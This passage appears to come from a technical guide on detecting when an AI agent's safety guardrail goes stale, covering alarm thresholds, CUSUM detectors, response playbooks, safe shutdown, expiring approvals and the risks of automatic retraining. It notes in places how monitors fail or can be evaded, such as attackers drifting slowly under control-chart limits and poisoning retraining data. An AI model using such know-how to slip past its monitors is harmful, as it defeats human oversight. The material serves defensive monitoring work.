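Process plants have numerical limits on how many alarms each operator should receive. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that require a timely response. It rates about 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, as very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. It defines more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191, a British guide for the same industries, also rates one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable, and rates one a minute as very likely unacceptable. It rates more than 100 alarms in ten minutes after a major upset as definitely excessive.

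These numbers could apply fairly directly to the guardrail's alarms about agents if people had to review them. At SafePred's false-positive rate of 4.5%, 100,000 safe actions a day would produce about 4,500 false flags, which is 30 times the acceptable load for one operator.

They don't suit staleness alarms, because an operator in a control room can often deal with an alarm in minutes, by closing a valve or starting a pump, while investigating a possibly stale guardrail takes eight hours in the running example. The definition of an alarm does carry over, so a signal that nobody has to act on belongs in a log. The limit on floods is also relevant, since a single website redesign could set off the detectors of 50 customers within an hour. Grouping those alarms into one incident keeps staff from opening 50 investigations.

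How people respond to alarms depends on how often the alarms are right, as well as on load. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten volunteers responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, and when only 25% were true, they ignored most of the true alarms too.

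Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

If the guardrail goes stale twice a year, about two in three of its staleness alarms are false. Staff who behaved like the volunteers would respond to only one alarm in three, whether or not it was real. But a stale guardrail stays stale, so if staff restart the detector after each alarm, it will raise another about half an hour later, and on average somebody would respond after about an hour and a half. False alarms from random variation come once every 100 days on average, so the chance of another within two hours is less than 0.1%.

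A second alarm is therefore much stronger evidence than the first, unless a false alarm has a lasting cause, such as a wrong baseline or a broken page that many agents keep visiting. Such an alarm will repeat just as one caused by real staleness does. The volunteers were also studied in a laboratory, with alarms minutes apart. People who see an alarm a few times a year may respond to every one, or may have forgotten what it means.

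### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals and banks usually find out eventually whether a patient had the disease or a borrower repaid the loan, and analysts can use these outcomes to check their drift scores. An AI operator, however, may never learn that an agent leaked a document. Practices that depend on knowing outcomes, such as waiting for complete labels before judging a model, are therefore less useful for AI monitors unless the operator pays for audits.

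Factories and process plants also have long, stable records. A chemical plant may run the same process for years, which gives engineers time to learn its normal variation. If a developer instead replaced the agent behind the guardrail every three weeks, learning the weekly cycle in each new agent's errors would take at least one of those weeks. A detector that averages one false alarm every 100 days would raise a false alarm during about 19% of versions, and no version would last long enough to confirm that average. The developer could avoid part of this problem by keeping the baseline at the stated miss rate of 5% instead of re-estimating it for each version.

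This difference is shrinking as other industries adopt the same technology. LinkedIn's engineers already had to deal with short-lived models, and Zhou and colleagues note that vendors of medical AI often update their products without announcing it. Hospitals that use such products have a less stable baseline than they would expect from their experience with older devices.

Finally, an attacker can study the monitor and change slowly enough to stay within the limits of a control chart. Wear and corrosion in a plant may be hard to detect, but they don't adapt to the alarm system. The methods that plants use against ordinary drift remain useful for website redesigns and new user habits. For people who are trying to get past the guardrail, fraud detection is a closer model, because the banks' opponents also adapt.

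## What to do when the alarm sounds

The guardrail's operator has only 8 hours to deal with a stale guardrail, so the response has to be ready before the first alarm.

### Confirming the alarm

About two-thirds of the guardrail's staleness alarms are false, so the first step is a quick second test. This test has to use new forecasts, because the old ones set off the alarm by having an unusually high number of misses.

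Staff can check the alarm by counting the misses among the next 2,000 forecasts, which takes 29 minutes. A fresh guardrail averages 100 misses and a stale one 160. If staff treat 130 or more misses as confirmation, and misses are independent, they will confirm about 0.2% of false alarms and dismiss about 0.5% of real ones. The test is much less reliable for small changes. If the miss rate has risen only to 6%, staff will dismiss the alarm about four times in five, so they should take a second alarm within a few days more seriously.

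A faulty log would produce extra misses in both tests, so someone should also check by hand that a few dozen of the misses are real.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful default for alarms about its models' behaviour. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Teams that are still unsure therefore pause the activity instead of discussing it further. The guardrail's operator could adopt the same rule, since the second test also takes about 30 minutes.

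### Finding out when the change began

If the alarm is real, staff need to know which of the guardrail's past approvals to review. As described earlier, the last time the CUSUM total stood at zero gives an estimate of the change point. To see why, let Wₜ be the running sum of the evidence without any resets. The CUSUM total is then

Sₜ = Wₜ − the lowest value of W so far,

so it stands at zero whenever W reaches a new low. W tends to fall while the guardrail is fresh and rise once it is stale, so its lowest point should lie close to the change.

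Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:00 and the total was last at zero at 13:40. The change may have come before 13:40, because a lucky run of correct forecasts soon after the change can bring the total back to zero. If we model the total as a continuous random walk, the last zero comes more than 600 checks after the change about 5% of the time, and more than 1,000 checks after it about 1.5% of the time. A review that starts 1,000 checks before the last zero, at about 13:25, should therefore include the true change in about 98% of cases. If a website redesign or a new agent version falls within those 1,000 checks, it is the likely cause.

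The review window ends when the guardrail stops making decisions alone. If that happens at 14:30, after the second test, the window contains about 4,500 actions. Checking them all at a minute each would take 75 hours, and on average they include less than one dangerous action that the guardrail missed. Staff should start with payments, deletions and files shared outside the company.

The window is much longer if staff verify only 1% of forecasts. Collecting 1,000 checks then takes a day, so the safety margin alone covers 100,000 actions.

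The last zero is a poor guide to when gradual drift began. In the earlier example of a 30-day climb from 5% to 8%, most of the extra dangerous actions get through before a CUSUM designed for 8% starts to rise, so a review that begins near the last zero would miss them. Staff can find an earlier starting point by running a more sensitive CUSUM over the stored record. One designed for 6% would start to rise around day 5, when only about one extra dangerous action has got through.

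### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what has changed and how quickly harm could follow.

| Response | When it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the blocking threshold | Dangerous actions still get somewhat raised risk scores | Does not help if the forecasts make them look harmless |
| Human review | People can judge the actions reliably | Reviewing every action at a minute each would take about 70 people at a time |
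| Rollback | A recent update to the agent or the guardrail caused the problem | Does not help if the websites have changed |
| Retraining | The environment or the correct answers have changed for good | Takes time, and the new version needs testing |
| Shutdown | The possible harm outweighs the lost work | Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt |

Operators will usually need a quick, reversible measure first and a lasting repair later. One quick measure is to have a person review all payments, deletions and outside sharing. If these make up 1% of actions, about 42 an hour need review, which one person can manage while others look for the cause. If the monitor is an activation probe and the model has been updated, resetting the threshold or realigning the activations may be enough to repair it.

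Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, a paper from March 2026, tried to automate this choice. Their controller monitors a classifier in three steps:

1. It compares recent inputs with a reference set and estimates the probability of four conditions: no drift, changed inputs, changed correct answers, or a change in one subgroup.
2. It requests correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
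3. If the limit is above 20%, it hands cases to a fallback, such as human reviewers, and schedules a rollback or retraining. Otherwise, it picks a cheap measure whose expected benefit outweighs its cost.

They tested it on image and review-text streams, not on AI safety monitors. The table shows their results for tissue images from a series of hospitals, with correct answers arriving 50 steps late. Costs are in arbitrary units; a rollback costs 1.5 and retraining costs 12.

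| Method | Total cost | Steps with too many errors | Detection delay in steps | Recovery time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
| Controller without the confidence limit | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The full controller detected drift only two steps sooner than the method that raised an alarm and did nothing else, but recovery took less than a third as long. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a prepared response can matter more than slightly faster detection.

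However, the numbers are hard to reconcile with the method. By the paper's definitions, every step between the drift and the recovery has too many errors, so a controller that takes 62 steps to recover cannot have had zero such steps. The controller also requests at most 64 answers at a time. Even if the classifier got all 64 right, the published formula would give a confidence limit of 31% at the first step. By step 1,000, it would take about 370 error-free answers to bring the limit down to 20%. Unless the controller pools answers from many steps, it would hand off every case from the start. The results are therefore weak evidence for this controller, though its rule of protecting users first and repairing the model afterwards is sensible.

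The same formula would be slow to confirm that a repaired guardrail is ready for service. If the measured miss rate is 5%, showing that the true rate is below 8% takes about 12,700 verified forecasts, or three hours of traffic, even at the first check. The formula is slow because it does not take into account that misses are rare. A confidence limit designed for small error rates would give the operator a faster answer.

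### Stopping safely

Shutting down the agent is not always the safest choice. If it stops halfway through moving a customer database, it may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Like a self-driving car, the agent needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe state.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of an autonomous car, the backup controller has a smaller safety specification than the main controller and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. For example, the main controller might have to obey traffic rules and reach its destination, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything. A smaller task is easier to verify, and weaker assumptions are more likely to still hold after the change that made the main world model wrong. There can be several levels of backup.

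A backup for the guardrail's agents could finish or undo the current transaction, refuse new ones, and allow only a fixed list of harmless actions. It must not use the guardrail's forecasts, because whatever set off the alarm may also have made them wrong. The switch to the backup has to happen while the system can still reach a safe state. If an agent can delete the only copy of a file in one step, the backup will have nothing to restore, so the operator has to make such steps reversible in advance.

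Stopping a job can be fast once someone decides to do it. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the system checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output from a model. A cache in that check causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, jobs get no output until it works again.

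The 35 seconds cover the halt but not detection. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity, and it gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the halt would account for only about 1% of the total. An alarm can also fail to trigger a halt. One of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not cause the expected stop, according to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026). Operators should therefore rehearse the whole sequence from alarm to halt.

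### Approval that expires

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, so that if someone forgets a recheck, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode instead of continuing to rely on an outdated monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

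A shorter period also strengthens a formal guarantee. If the chance of error is one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of avoiding any error is 37% over 1,000 steps and 90% over 100 steps.

If a change comes u days after the last scheduled recheck, a perfect recheck every T days finds it T − u days later. When the change is equally likely to come at any time, the average delay is T/2, whatever the size of the change. The table compares a perfect recheck every 30 days with the guardrail's CUSUM, using the first-order formula and assuming each detector is designed for the change that occurs.

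| Miss rate rises from 5% to | Average delay with CUSUM | Average delay with monthly rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 29 minutes | 15 days |
| 5.8% | 6 hours | 15 days |
| 5.1% | 15 days | 15 days |
| 5.01% | More than 4 years | 15 days |

When a change does harm quickly, CUSUM detects it far sooner than rechecks do. To meet the six-hour limit with rechecks alone, the operator would need one every 12 hours, or 730 a year. At eight hours of staff time each, that is about three full-time jobs.

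The advantage of rechecks in the last row is mostly theoretical, because no real recheck is perfect. Measuring the miss rate precisely enough to see a rise of 0.01 points would take about 19 million forecasts, or 190 days of traffic. Rechecks are useful mainly for finding problems the running detector doesn't look for, because staff can update the list of approved contractors, write new dangerous test cases and check the miss rate on rare actions. The guardrail's operator should use CUSUM for sudden damage and an expiry date for problems that don't change forecast errors.

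### The danger of automatic updates

A guardrail that retrains itself on recent data to stay up to date could learn to treat a dangerous change as normal. Suppose attackers find a kind of action that the guardrail wrongly allows, and eight such actions get through each day. If the guardrail retrains every month and labels everything it allowed as safe, its next training set will contain about 240 attacks labeled safe. Retraining then reinforces the mistake, and forecast errors may fall.

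The survey *Towards Safe World Models* treats feedback and updating as a separate stage where both ordinary errors and deliberate attacks can enter a system. It warns that errors can persist through updates.

Adapting without correct answers carries a related risk. The method that Lamaakal and colleagues tested makes a classifier more confident about recent inputs, so if the correct answers have changed, it can make the classifier more confident in the wrong ones. In their simulations, adaptation cut the error rate by about 7 percentage points when the inputs had changed, but by only 3 when the correct answers had. Retraining with correct answers cut it by 8.5 and 10.5 points, respectively.

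The old guardrail's measured error rates, its thresholds and any proof based on its world model don't carry over to the retrained version. Frequent retraining can make it impossible to replace them. Measuring the miss rate precisely can take about two days of traffic, so a guardrail that retrains daily would change before the measurement was finished.

A safer procedure is to train a candidate replacement and run it alongside the current guardrail without letting it decide anything. Staff can then examine cases where the two disagree, especially actions that only the old version would block. They should also keep a set of dangerous cases out of training and change the correct answers only with a person's approval. They should keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

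### Restarting the detector

After a false alarm, staff can reset the CUSUM total to zero and keep the old baseline. After a repair, they have to decide what now counts as normal. If the stated miss rate is still 5% and the repaired guardrail meets it, the detector can restart immediately with that figure.

If the repaired guardrail behaves differently, the detector needs a new baseline. For instance, if the guardrail now misses 4% of forecasts, a detector set for a rise from 5% to 8% would probably fail to detect a rise to 6%. A full day of data would give the new rate a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points.

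During that day, a detector that relies on the new baseline can't detect changes, because it has nothing to compare the data with. Worse, any change that occurs then becomes part of the baseline. If the miss rate rises from 4% to 6% after six hours, the day's average is 5.5%, and the detector will later treat 6% as almost normal. With two changes a year, the chance of one on any given day is only about 0.5%. But the day after a repair is riskier than most because, for example, a website redesign that caused the first alarm may still be spreading to other pages.

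The operator can avoid most of this gap by collecting the baseline while the candidate runs alongside the old guardrail, with the fallback still in place. Once the new guardrail takes over, a second detector with the fixed 5% limit can keep running, and hourly tests with planted dangerous actions can reveal failures that neither detector would catch. Staff should compare the baseline's first and last hours, allowing for the normal daily cycle. If the miss rate rose, they should find out why before accepting the baseline.
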